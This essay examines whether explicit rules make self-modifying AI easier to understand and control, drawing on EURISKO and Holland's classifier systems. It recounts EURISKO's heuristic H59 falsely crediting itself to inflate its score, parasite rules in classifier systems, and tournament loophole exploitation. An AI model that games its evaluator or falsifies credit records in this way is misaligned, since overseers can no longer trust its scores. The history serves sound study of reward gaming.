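A researcher in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, pointed to methods that approximate a trained model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. A person can trace any answer back through the questions, which the researcher considered an advantage over neural networks. Someone else asked about a tree that imitated GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A person could trace any one of its decisions but would still find it very hard to predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. Both could be right, because a system can be transparent without being predictable.

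Another objection was that people who build a model by hand do connect the names to the world, since they decide how each name relates to the inputs. Wentworth replied that variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He conceded that the problem is much worse in a system of the same size that generates its own structure. His critic took this to mean that hand-built models are more interpretable. Wentworth answered that the comparison was unfair, because a logical system could match a neural network only if it also generated its own structure, since nobody could write all of it by hand. A fair test would therefore compare learned rules with learned weights.

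Wentworth's argument is a good reply to anyone who cites a short list of expert rules as proof that symbolic AI is transparent. It is less decisive against the systems in this history, because most of them learned new rules in a vocabulary that people had chosen. Rule 5 in the heating program uses only words the owner already knew. The designers of a classifier system can translate a condition such as 1#1 because they decided what information each digit would carry. The argument applies fully when a program makes up a new concept. AM could define one by altering the code for an old one, and a person then had to work out what the result was, much as Wentworth describes.

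In one exchange, Wentworth and a commenter used "interpretable" in different senses. The commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It would fail in autumn, but anyone who read the code could predict that, so the commenter called it interpretable. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because what it detects is not really trees. The commenter's sense seems more useful for control, because an owner who can predict when a detector will fail can switch it off beforehand.

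Another argument was that structure helps even when the names do not. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of inference on an enormous causal diagram, that would be great progress, even if they had no idea what the nodes meant. People who build the diagram directly already have this knowledge. Wentworth said he at least partly accepted the argument. Similarly, a person who cannot make sense of a learned rule in a production system still knows that it will do nothing until its conditions match, and can find out when it fired.

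### When the knowledge has to cover a large world

Probabilistic models today often have a handful of parameters that people chose and understand. Byrnes also expects that a model powerful enough for general intelligence would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, all inferred from data, and that nobody would have time to name them.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argued that neural networks are hard to understand because of what they have learned, not because they consist of large matrices of numbers. A model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 needs some representation of nearly everything people write about, and 1a3orn predicted "with high confidence" that any other kind of model that did as well would also be very hard to interpret at first.

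1a3orn also argued that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units. Animal brains work that way, and neural networks quickly overtook translation and image-recognition systems that people had spent years designing. Among systems of connected units, the ones built from matrices should be the easiest to study. Neurons in a brain fire at irregular times, and in some analogue hardware just reading the strength of a connection would be a major undertaking, whereas researchers can copy a digital network and inspect or change any number in it. 1a3orn mentions experiments in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving program by changing a single internal activation.

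These comparisons are with brains and analogue machines, so they do not show that a network is easier to study than a set of rules. The claim about the subject matter is more relevant, and it has a consequence that 1a3orn did not discuss. Soar, EURISKO and the classifier systems learned about very small domains compared with all human writing, so they should have been fairly easy to understand if the difficulty comes from the domain. If people struggled with them anyway, the rules or the learning process must have been partly responsible.

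One reader thought 1a3orn's position undermined itself, because interpreting a network means translating it into something more abstract and structured. If that is possible, the reader argued, it is reasonable to wish people had built the structured version in the first place.

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence could be written, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He draws partly on Shane Legg's 2006 proof that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. He also draws on data compression. A file compressed as far as possible looks random, because any visible pattern would have allowed further compression.

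Wyeth calls the post "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", and the step from complexity to noise is the weakest part. A telephone directory is complex in Legg's sense, since no short program could generate it, but anyone can look up a number in it. The early rule-writing programs were also far from maximally compressed. EURISKO kept names, dates and running times it did not need, and these made it easier to read.

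In a comment on Wyeth's post, Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by asking where a program would keep the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write such facts into the source code, the code becomes horribly complicated because the world is complicated. If the program learns them, the source code can be short and clear, but the code that trained GPT-3 was also short and clear. Likewise, a person can fully understand chunking, Soar's fixed method of learning, and still know very little about the rules that a particular Soar program has learned.

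Wyeth also questioned whether a simple program is any safer, because safety depends on what a program optimises, and a complicated program that optimises the same thing may be about as safe. This suggests that a flawed evaluator in a rule-writing program will favour bad rules, however readable they are. Rule 3 in the heating program would have credited the same action even if the program had stored its knowledge as weights. Another comment on the post argued that even very simple systems with a transparent structure can behave unpredictably, especially when they modify themselves.

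People on the other side of the 2025 discussions argued that engineers get secure systems by restricting how they build them, not that every rule-based program is safe. Proving that a program has some property can be easy if its programmers wrote it with the proof in mind, but almost impossible for an arbitrary program that already exists. This is a reason to limit what a program may write into itself. EURISKO's protected meta-level was a small restriction of this kind, but the program was free to rewrite almost everything else.

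### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Hardly anyone in these arguments disputes that a person can read a single rule but can't understand a large enough collection of them. The remaining disagreements are partly factual, and the history of working systems provides evidence on five of them.

- Gaming. If the evaluator matters more than the form of the knowledge, programs that wrote readable rules should have found ways to earn high scores without doing what their designers wanted. Readable rules might still have helped people catch them.
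- Understanding. Wentworth's argument implies that people will have most trouble with concepts a program invents. Rules that a program builds from familiar terms should stay easier to read, at least one at a time.
- Growth. McCarthy thought that once a program could reason properly on a small scale, adding complexity would be easy. Minsky and Weizenbaum expected programmers to lose the ability to predict a program as it grew.
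- Correction. In the TEIRESIAS session, one new rule repaired three errors. Weizenbaum would expect changes to a large system to do damage elsewhere, and it matters how often that happened when the program had written some of the rules itself.
- The comparison with neural networks. Byrnes and 1a3orn doubt that symbolic systems would keep much of an advantage if they had to learn as much as networks do. A direct test would need learned rules and learned weights that perform about equally well on the same task.

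## EURISKO: whether self-written heuristics did what their designer wanted

EURISKO gives the most direct evidence about gaming of any program in this history, because at first its rules could change anything in the program, including the code that scored them. Most of that evidence comes from a 1983 paper by Lenat, who designed the program, ran it and judged its results. The paper is therefore not an independent test, but it describes several failures in detail.

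### Units, slots and agendas

EURISKO kept its knowledge in records that Lenat called units. Each unit has a set of named slots, and each slot holds a value or points to other units. In June 1981 Lenat typed in a unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game about fleets of spaceships. After EURISKO had worked on the game for some time, the unit included these entries:

| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
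|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon type, defensive weapon type, physical game object | The classes that energy guns belong to |
| InitialWorth | 500 | The starting value of Worth |
| Worth | 100 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 | How useful this unit has been to EURISKO |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | Of nine weapons that EURISKO checked, one was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |

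MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 because EURISKO spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. Worth fell from 500 to 100 over dozens of simulated battles because a fleet could buy enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and ships that relied on them kept losing.

EURISKO also derived a rule from these defeats that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one of the game's ranges is probably not worth having in large numbers. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, but Lenat thought armour was the bigger cause of the defeats. He still considered the rule a good one. EURISKO had derived it from the wrong cause, and someone who read only the finished rule would have had no reason to suspect this.

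Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could work on another. In the first version, each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, some of which held more than a page of Lisp code. When EURISKO altered or combined such large pieces, the results were terrible. Over six years, Lenat divided the two slots into dozens of narrower ones, such as ThenFinallyPrint for what a rule prints at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce workable rules. Short pieces with a known purpose are also easier for a person to read, but Lenat mainly wanted to make the rules easier for the program to change.

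EURISKO ran in three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. The inner loop chose heuristics that might help with the task. Afterwards the program recorded how long the task took, how much memory it used and how many rules succeeded. One task in Lenat's (1981) log of a run on 20 March is to find examples of perfect squares. It has a priority of 825, a reason in plain English (studying a concept requires examples of it) and the note "CreditTo H7", which apparently names the heuristic that proposed it. In another log from four days later, the program printed the same task as a full sentence, with 825 labelled "AlmostCertain" and no mention of H7 (Lenat, 1981).

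Heuristics were a minority of what EURISKO produced. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it started from about 200 concepts, considered another thousand, and rated 200 of those interesting, which people later confirmed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

### A rule change that EURISKO caught by itself

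Lenat followed one ordinary case from start to finish. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Another heuristic was to try generalising anything that had often succeeded, so EURISKO put a task to generalise H12 on an agenda.

When EURISKO reached the task, one of the heuristics that applied operated on the quicker of H12's two relevance tests, which joined its conditions with AND. The heuristic made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND, which Lenat called H12′.

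This made the test much easier to pass. With two independent conditions that each held half the time, for example, H12 would have passed a quarter of the time and H12′ three quarters. But H12′ passed the careful test no more often than H12 had, and its quick test was hardly any faster, so the change only gave EURISKO more useless candidates to examine.

EURISKO detected this from its records and deleted H12′. It then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in an If slot, another prohibited generalising a quick relevance test, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of its results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

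As Lenat had hoped, EURISKO found and undid a bad change it had made to one of its own rules, then guarded against a repeat, all without help. However, the fault was easy to detect because H12′ did more work for the same result and EURISKO was already counting both. The lessons also went well beyond the evidence. A permanent ban on replacing AND with OR has little support if it comes from one failure, and Lenat gave no figures on whether the surviving rules ever blocked a good change.

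EURISKO learned a subtler lesson about AND while working on Lisp programs. It had been generalising functions by removing one of the conditions joined by AND, and this often caused errors. It arrived at the heuristic that AND sometimes means "do in sequence" and sometimes implies no order, and that removing a condition is likely to work only in the second case. Lisp checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails, so an early condition can protect a later one, for instance by checking that a list is not empty before the program reads its first item. Rule 3 in the heating program contained a mistake of this kind. EURISKO had found a general warning against such mistakes and written it in a form that people could also use.

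### H59 and the protected code

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it but at first could not understand why it did so well. He found out by monitoring it as it ran. Whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers, and so shared the credit for other heuristics' work.

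H59 also spoiled records that people and other heuristics relied on. Lenat had included each unit's creator in the records partly so that the program could find patterns, such as how well a new heuristic's attempts had turned out. Because H59 was listed as a discoverer of every good conjecture, anyone who used those lists to judge which heuristics worked would have got the wrong answer.

If Lenat had deleted H59, EURISKO could have written another rule like it. He reported that this general kind of "finessing" of the evaluator was particularly difficult to prevent. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might write there, so he finally set apart the protected meta-level.

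Lenat did not describe what the protected code contained or whether any later rule got around it. Protecting the calculation of Worth would probably not have been enough, because H59, as he described it, left the calculation alone and gave it false information. To stop that, the protected code would also have had to control which heuristics could add their names to a conjecture and check that they had contributed to it.

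Both sides of the argument about explicit rules can cite this case. H59 had its own name, score and unit, so Lenat knew which part of the program to watch. After watching it, he could describe the fault in one sentence and see that the problem was the rules' access to the evaluator, not just one bad rule. A more opaque program might have kept producing inflated scores without giving him a way to find the cause.

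But the explicit form did not stop EURISKO from writing H59, and Lenat read the rule without seeing the trick. He did not print its text, so it is hard to know how obscure it was. He probably missed the trick because only half of it was in H59. An instruction to add a name to a list looks harmless unless the reader is also thinking about the separate code that rewards every name on it. H59's high score helped to expose it, because Lenat thought it was a wonderful discovery and examined it closely. A rule that gave itself credit for one conjecture in ten might have received a middling score and attracted no attention.

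### Other faults in the rules and the code

Lenat called a second bug "even stranger". During what he described as a daring but ill-advised experiment by the program, EURISKO produced a heuristic saying that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to delete. The rule was easy to understand, but that did not limit the damage. If EURISKO had taken the rules in a different order, it could have deleted both H59 and H12's useful successors before it reached this one.

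EURISKO's work on Lisp led to more serious faults, because EURISKO was itself a Lisp program. In Lisp, EQ tests whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents. EURISKO worked out from examples that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, then replaced EQUAL with EQ in some parts of its own code and EQ with EQUAL in others. EQ is faster, and EURISKO had a general heuristic for replacing any function with a faster one that could "often" do the same job. But EQ and EQUAL can give different results, and Lenat reported that most of the changes from EQUAL to EQ were "downright bugs". Most of the changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless. A few of the changes improved the program.

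One heuristic suggested that EURISKO always try EQ before using EQUAL, and this saved time. Lenat was surprised, because EQUAL should already have been quick when its two arguments were the same object. The speedup exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp, which its maintainers then fixed.

EURISKO next defined the class of expressions for which EQ and EQUAL always agree. Lisp programmers call these atoms, the basic symbols from which they build everything else. With a unit for atoms, the program could overwrite data that Lisp stores with each one, and so "destroy its environment", as Lenat put it. He added that the damage was hard to prevent once EURISKO had this ability. The program eventually put EQ in a class of fast but dangerous functions, along with NCONC, which joins lists by altering the originals instead of copying them. Lenat thought any Lisp programmer would find that class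 useful. But EURISKO formed it only after the functions had caused errors, and a programmer would have wanted the warning beforehand.

Despite these failures, Lenat's experience with EURISKO partly supports explicit representation. He reported that its automatic programming succeeded only when it modified functions he had written as units. Each slot in a unit held a small piece of code with a known purpose, format and usual running time, so the program could change it sensibly. Changing a large block of Lisp code without that information almost never worked. He compared a large program to thousands of pieces in an unstable equilibrium, where a random change is far more likely to cause an error than an improvement.

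Lenat had intended to write a unit for every function in EURISKO, but had covered only about half of them by the time of the paper. The missing units may have contributed to the bugs that appeared whenever the program changed its own control code, though Lenat blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. He did not describe any of those bugs, so we cannot tell whether better units would have prevented them.

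EURISKO once departed harmlessly from Lenat's design. Lenat had built the program without a distinction between rules and metarules, the rules that can operate on other rules, because he believed none was needed. EURISKO defined a separate class of metarules anyway, and kept it because running a metarule on another rule usually took much longer than running it on an ordinary concept. To test a rule, the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts. Lenat agreed in hindsight that the separate class made sense.

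Users had limited power to change what EURISKO was doing during a session, because the program treated their instructions only as requests. How deferential it seemed depended on the kind of user it inferred was typing. Lenat wrote that AI researchers enjoy seeing a program keep full control, but that for mathematicians EURISKO had to "simulate being a quite subservient program". The user's apparent authority therefore also came from the program's rules. Lenat had more reliable control because he could stop the program, edit its units and restart it, and he relied heavily on this in the project that made EURISKO famous.

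### A tournament where loopholes were welcome

*Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron* is a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than 100 pages of rules govern the designs. The player chooses about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, engines and weapons, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. With ten options for each feature, there would be 10⁵⁰ ways to build a single ship. The battles involve few tactical decisions, so the better fleet usually wins.

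Lenat entered the 1981 national tournament, held over the July 4 weekend in San Mateo, California. Neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before. He gave EURISKO 146 new units describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had calculated with their own mathematical model that about 20 giant ships would be best.

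EURISKO altered the fleet and simulated a battle between the old and new versions. To explain the result, it listed the differences between the two fleets and wrote several candidate rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. This is much more careful than the credit assignment in the heating program. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, EURISKO kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different fleet.

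Armour grew heavier, ships became slower and more numerous, and large numbers of small missiles gradually replaced the big guns. The final fleet had 96 ships. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post by collins355 on a forum for players of the game, reproduces the fleet listing, in which 75 of the ships belong to one slow, heavily armoured class. In a typical battle, 20 conventional ships destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46.

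The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. EURISKO found this design by accident, when one side in a simulated battle had only a lifeboat left and the other side could not destroy it. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if EURISKO's fleet began to lose, he could leave only this ship in the line, withdraw and repair the others, and effectively restart the battle as many times as he needed to. The opponent made some calculations and surrendered.

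These tactics had little to do with real naval warfare. Another tactic used the rule for crew injuries, under which a hit cuts the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat described such discoveries as loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen. He was happy with them because he wanted to win the tournament, and EURISKO's score in simulated battles was a good measure of that goal. If he had wanted advice for a real navy, the crew of 101 would have been gaming just as H59 was. The program searched for high scores in the same way in both cases, and someone reading its rules could not tell from them which high scores the designer would want. Lenat could approve of one and object to the other because he knew what he wanted from each.

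Players still disagree about whether the fleet respected the spirit of the game. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion on another *Traveller* forum, Pete defends the mass of armoured ships but calls the lifeboat tactic "way over the line". Another player objects to the fleet's drop tanks (fuel tanks that ships can discard) because the fleet met the long-distance travel requirement only on paper. A third replies that the rules as written allowed this, and that using the tanks seems to have been Lenat's idea, not the program's.

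About every 12 hours of running time, usually the morning after an overnight run, Lenat went through EURISKO's results. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game by the time of the paper, so at that rate he would have done this more than 100 times. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time.

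The morning reviews are good evidence that explicit rules helped with control, since Lenat could hardly have sorted the night's heuristics so quickly without being able to read them. But because of these reviews, the tournament does not show what EURISKO's heuristics would have done without supervision. Lenat was part of the evaluator, and a rule that puzzled him was less likely to be rewarded than one he could follow. The surviving heuristics were therefore probably easier to read and better behaved than a typical sample of what the program wrote.

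### The second tournament

After EURISKO's win, the organisers began closing the loopholes. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) proposed abolishing repairs during a battle and giving any attacker a small chance of hitting the smallest ships. Housman, who ran some of the tournament games, wrote that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had been winning, which surprised many people, and that one game had gone on for 550 rounds without a result.

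The draft also suggests that EURISKO was not the only source of strange designs. Housman complained that designers were buying weapons "not to fight with" but to soak up damage, which was also the purpose of the single laser on most of EURISKO's ships. Some of these designers may have copied Lenat, whose winning fleet had appeared in a *Traveller* magazine. But the runner-up in July 1981 had also brought a heavily armoured fleet with few large weapons, so at least one person had reached part of the same answer independently.

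Many of EURISKO's old designs and specific rules were useless in 1982, but Lenat reported that most of its general heuristics still held. The most general was that the best choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. In 1981 this had meant 96 ships out of a possible 100, with agility just above the minimum. Under the new rules, it quickly led to a ship with practically no defences, which had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour. The fleet won, and the last opponent again resigned without firing a shot.

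This is some of the best evidence that EURISKO's heuristics could be useful beyond the exact conditions in which it had found them. Lenat later recalled that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, which would not have been long enough to find a winning fleet the first time. But the copy of Housman's draft in Lenat's files dates from 4 February 1982, five months before the tournament. So he may have known about many of the changes well in advance, and the general heuristics may have contributed less in that last week than his account suggests.

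### How later accounts changed the story

The H59 story became better known than the paper it came from. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style profile based partly on interviews with Lenat, describes a heuristic whose Worth kept rising although it "performed no useful function". In Johnson's version, the heuristic searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. In Lenat's earlier account, H59 acted whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, and listed itself as one of several discoverers.

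H59 would have been easier to catch if it put its name on finished work, because that work would have existed before H59 changed it. If it added itself at the moment of discovery, it would have looked much more like a real contributor. Lenat's description fits better with his report that he had to monitor H59 to understand it.

Johnson concluded that the heuristic had "learned how to cheat", which suggests an intention that Lenat's account doesn't require. EURISKO only had to produce a rule that added a name to a list, perhaps by altering another rule, and the evaluator then raised the new rule's score. Johnson also left out the protected code and Lenat's explanation of why ordinary safeguards would not work, which makes H59 look like a bug that a programmer might fix quickly.

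Only Johnson's profile reports the number of simulated battles before the first tournament, which it gives as about 10,000. That figure is plausible, since 1,300 hours would allow nearly eight minutes per battle and Lenat said each lasted between 2 and 30 minutes. The profile is also the only source for why EURISKO did not compete again. In the 1983 paper Lenat was looking forward to that year's tournament, but he told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the event if he entered and won a third time.

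The story of the rule against machine-made rules also changed in retelling. In a 1984 book on expert systems, quoted by Kenyon, the researcher Richard Forsyth wrote that EURISKO had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, and that the first machine-made rule it erased was the one that ordered the deletions. Lenat mentioned only an ill-advised experiment, and said the rule was "one of" the first to go. Forsyth's version makes the program sound more reasonable and the ending more complete. Forsyth also took the episode as a sign of "rudimentary self-consciousness", whereas Lenat thought he had been lucky.

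### What the recovered code can confirm

For four decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this against the program. He did not share the code, and when people asked for it in later years, he said he had not kept a copy. One commenter in *lets reimplement eurisko*, a LessWrong forum discussion, found it "extremely difficult to believe" that the program had worked as advertised. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposed testing whether people could produce a winning fleet without EURISKO's methods. If ordinary search could do it, the tournament results would be little evidence of the value of heuristics that a program writes for itself.

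The code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a programmer using the name White_Flame searched for three file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis on AM. The search led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, where Lenat's directory had been password-protected until he died. The directory held the code for both programs, files on *Traveller*, and the logs and tournament draft from 1981 and 1982. Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat had used.

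This settles the basic doubt about whether EURISKO existed, since it still runs. The surviving logs also match the paper's description of how the program worked, with numbered priorities, reasons in English and a record of which heuristic deserved credit. The credit record matters for H59 because it shows that by March 1981 EURISKO was keeping credit information that a rule could falsify.

Nobody has yet confirmed the more famous claims from the code. The instructions with seveno4's copy of Lenat's program explain how to compile it, start it and stop it with Control-D, but do not mention H59 or *Traveller*. White_Flame thought the code looked complete but warned that it was dense and often uncommented, and that the EURISKO and *Traveller* files were harder to tell apart than those for AM. Lenat also changed the program constantly, so the surviving version may not be the one that produced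 H59 or either fleet.

Anyone with the code could now test much of what Lenat reported. They could remove the protected code, if this version has it, and see how often EURISKO writes rules that assign themselves credit for other rules' work. They could also let the program design a fleet without anyone deleting its bad heuristics each morning. Lenat never reported a run without these morning reviews, so his estimate that he deserved 60% of the credit is the only measure of how much they mattered.

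## Whether rules gamed their scoring in other systems

H59 inflated its score in one program built by one person, so it could have been an isolated case. EURISKO was unusual in giving its rules access to nearly all of its own code. John Holland's classifier systems make a good comparison because their rules cannot read or change the code that scores them, whereas Lenat added a similar protection to EURISKO only after H59. Their scoring is also a few lines of arithmetic, so anyone can work out on paper which rules it will favour.

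### How the bucket brigade pays rules

Holland revised his first classifier system, CS-1, into a design that remained standard for many years. A rule's condition is still a string of 0s, 1s and #s, and its action posts a message, another string, to a shared list. Some messages come from sensors, some drive outputs such as motors, and others carry information from one rule to the next.

Each rule has a strength, S, which does the same job as Worth in EURISKO. Rules whose conditions match a message on the list bid for the right to act, and each bid is a fixed fraction, k, of the rule's strength. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that posted the messages it matched, and keeps any reward that its own action brings. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. If P is everything the rule receives, its new strength is

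S − kS + P.

A rule's strength, S, stops changing when the bid it gives up, kS, equals the amount it receives, P, so S = P/k. If k is 0.1, a rule that receives 300 whenever it acts will end up with a strength of 3,000 and a bid of 300.

Suppose that three rules, L, M and N, always act in that order, that N's action brings a reward of 300, and that all three start with a strength of 1,000.

| | L | M | N |
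|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After run 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| After run 2 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,380 |
| After run 3 | 1,002 | 1,056 | 1,542 |

In the first run, only N gains. In the second, N's larger bid raises M, and in the third, M's larger bid raises L by 2 points. All three rules will eventually reach 3,000. This shares credit more fairly than the heating program, which gave it all to the last action, but the reward takes a long time to reach the start of a long chain. Meanwhile, the system may delete an early rule that the whole chain depends on.

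The genetic algorithm again handles deletion, here by breeding from strong rules and replacing weak ones with the offspring. Swapping everything after the first digit of the conditions 1#1 and 00#, for example, produces 10# and 0#1. Strength therefore determines both which rule acts and which rules reproduce, so a rule that gains undeserved strength benefits in both ways.

### A rule that is right half the time

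A hypothetical maze has two equally common kinds of junction, A and B. At A the correct move is left, which earns 1,000. At B the correct move is right, which earns 300, and turning left earns nothing. The system already has a correct rule for B, with a strength of 3,000 and a bid of 300. The genetic algorithm then produces an overgeneral rule that turns left at both kinds of junction.

The overgeneral rule earns 1,000 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 500. With k at 0.1, its strength settles around 5,000 and its bid around 500 (between about 474 and 526 if the junctions alternate). It therefore outbids the correct rule at B every time, and the system earns nothing there. The system averages 500 per junction, but would average 650 with the right move at both. The overgeneral rule is also stronger than the correct rule at B, so the genetic algorithm is more likely to breed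 from it.

A rule that turned left only at A could correct this. It would earn 1,000, bid 1,000 and win at A every time. The overgeneral rule would then act only at B, where it would lose a tenth of its strength with each turn and fall below the correct rule after five turns. But this remedy depends on rewarding only the rule that wins the bidding. Some later classifier systems reward every rule that recommended the chosen action, so the overgeneral rule would still collect its 1,000 at A.

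The computer scientist Tim Kovacs called rules like this "strong overgenerals". His *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004) describes them as the Achilles' heel of systems that score rules by strength, and uses them to explain why such systems had long done badly on some relatively simple tasks. Soar could also learn overgeneral rules, but for reasons unrelated to reward.

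Strong overgenerals depend on what Kovacs calls bias in the reward function. In the maze, the correct move earns more at A than at B. If turning right at B also earned 1,000, the correct rule would bid 1,000 and beat the overgeneral rule's 500. The overgeneral rule outbids the correct rule only when the reward for turning right at B falls below 500. *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* sets out the minimal conditions for these rules to survive and indicates what kinds of reward function avoid them.

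Giving every correct action the same reward can prevent the problem when each action is rewarded separately. However, Kovacs showed in *Strength or Accuracy?* (2000) that the bias is built into all but trivial tasks that take several steps. Many learning systems discount a reward more the further away it is. If each step back from the goal reduces the value by 30%, the right move is worth 1,000 at the last step, 700 one step earlier and 490 one step before that. A value of 490 is already low enough for a rule like the one in the maze to win.

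The bucket brigade gives about the same strength to a rule that is right half the time and a rule that reliably earns 500, so it cannot distinguish them. Justin Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, approached this as an economist and found that rules under the bucket brigade are generally risk-neutral. Smith noted that economists and biologists both expect successful behaviour under uncertainty to take account of how much outcomes vary. The variation in the first rule's rewards would also have been a useful warning that the rule was treating two different situations as one.

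Holland had hoped that general and specific rules would work together in what he called a default hierarchy, where a general rule covers the usual case and more specific rules override it in the exceptions. "Turn left" and "turn right at B" would make a good hierarchy if the exception could win at B. Designers tried to help exceptions by multiplying each bid by the rule's specificity, s, the proportion of its condition that is not #. The bid becomes ksS, and strength settles where ksS = P. The bid therefore returns to P whatever the value of s, and the specific rule gains no long-run advantage in the bidding. Its strength settles at P/(ks), which is lower for a specific rule than for a general one with the same income, so the genetic algorithm becomes less likely to breed from the exception.

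### Rules that collect payment without contributing

The bucket brigade also rewards rules for posting a matching message at the right time, even if they do nothing useful. Suppose a classifier system controls the heating from the earlier example. One rule shuts the window and posts the message 101. The heater rule, whose condition 1#1 matches this message, turns on the heater and passes its bid of 300 to the window rule. The genetic algorithm then produces a rule that posts 111 at the same time as the window rule acts, but does nothing to the room. The heater rule's condition matches both messages, so it splits its bid between the two rules.

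The window rule's income falls from 300 to 150, and its strength gradually falls from 3,000 to 1,500. The useless rule also ends up at 1,500, so the genetic algorithm has no basis for favoring either. If it deletes the window rule, the heater rule will keep firing on the message 111 with the window open. The room will stay cold and the reward will stop. The useless rule will then slowly lose its strength, but the system will already have lost the rule it needed.

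Robert Smith, who studied how classifier systems use internal messages as a memory, and other researchers called such rules parasites. A parasite raises its score much as H59 did, by appearing on the list of contributors to a success, but it does not need to alter any records. Because the scoring code is working as Holland designed it, protecting that code, as Lenat did in EURISKO, would not stop parasites.

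Parasites and overgeneral rules may be easier to find in a classifier system than similar faults in a neural network, since each rule has its own strength and a record of the strength it has gained and lost. But the useless heating rule looks like any other rule that posts a message. To see that it contributes nothing, a person would have to know what the other rules do with 111, or remove the rule and check whether the room still warms up.

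By 1989 researchers had modified Holland's full design for classifier systems many times and still found it difficult to get the behaviour he had envisaged. In a critical review that year, Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg discussed a central conflict in the design. The rules in a chain have to cooperate to earn a reward, but they compete with each other to reproduce. A rule's strength measures the reward that reaches it, while the designer cares about how well the whole set performs. Wilson and Goldberg suggested letting groups of rules that work together reproduce as a unit, which they called a corporation. Interest in the full design declined, and Wilson's simpler systems revived the field in the 1990s.

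### XCS and scoring by accuracy

Wilson's XCS, from 1995, uses separate numbers for choosing actions and for selecting rules to breed, where earlier systems used one number for both. Each rule predicts the reward its action will bring, and the system uses these predictions to choose what to do. But the genetic algorithm favours rules whose predictions are accurate, whether the predicted reward is large or small.

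After a reward R, a rule moves its prediction, p, a small fraction of the way towards R. It also keeps a running estimate of its error, e, which it moves by the same fraction towards the size of the latest mistake, |R − p|. XCS gives full accuracy, 1, to any rule whose error is below a small tolerance, e₀. Above that, a common version of the formula is

accuracy = 0.1 × (e/e₀)⁻⁵,

which drops very quickly. The rule's fitness then moves towards its share of the total accuracy among the rules that match the same situation and recommend the same action.

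In the maze, the rule that turns left at both junctions predicts about 500 and is wrong by about 500 every time. With a tolerance of 10, its accuracy is less than a billionth. A rule for turning left only at A correctly predicts 1,000 and has an accuracy of 1. A rule for turning left only at B correctly predicts 0 and also has an accuracy of 1. Turning left at B is a bad move, but XCS keeps the rule because it is informative. With both of these rules in place, the system predicts 0 for turning left at B and 300 for turning right, so it turns right.

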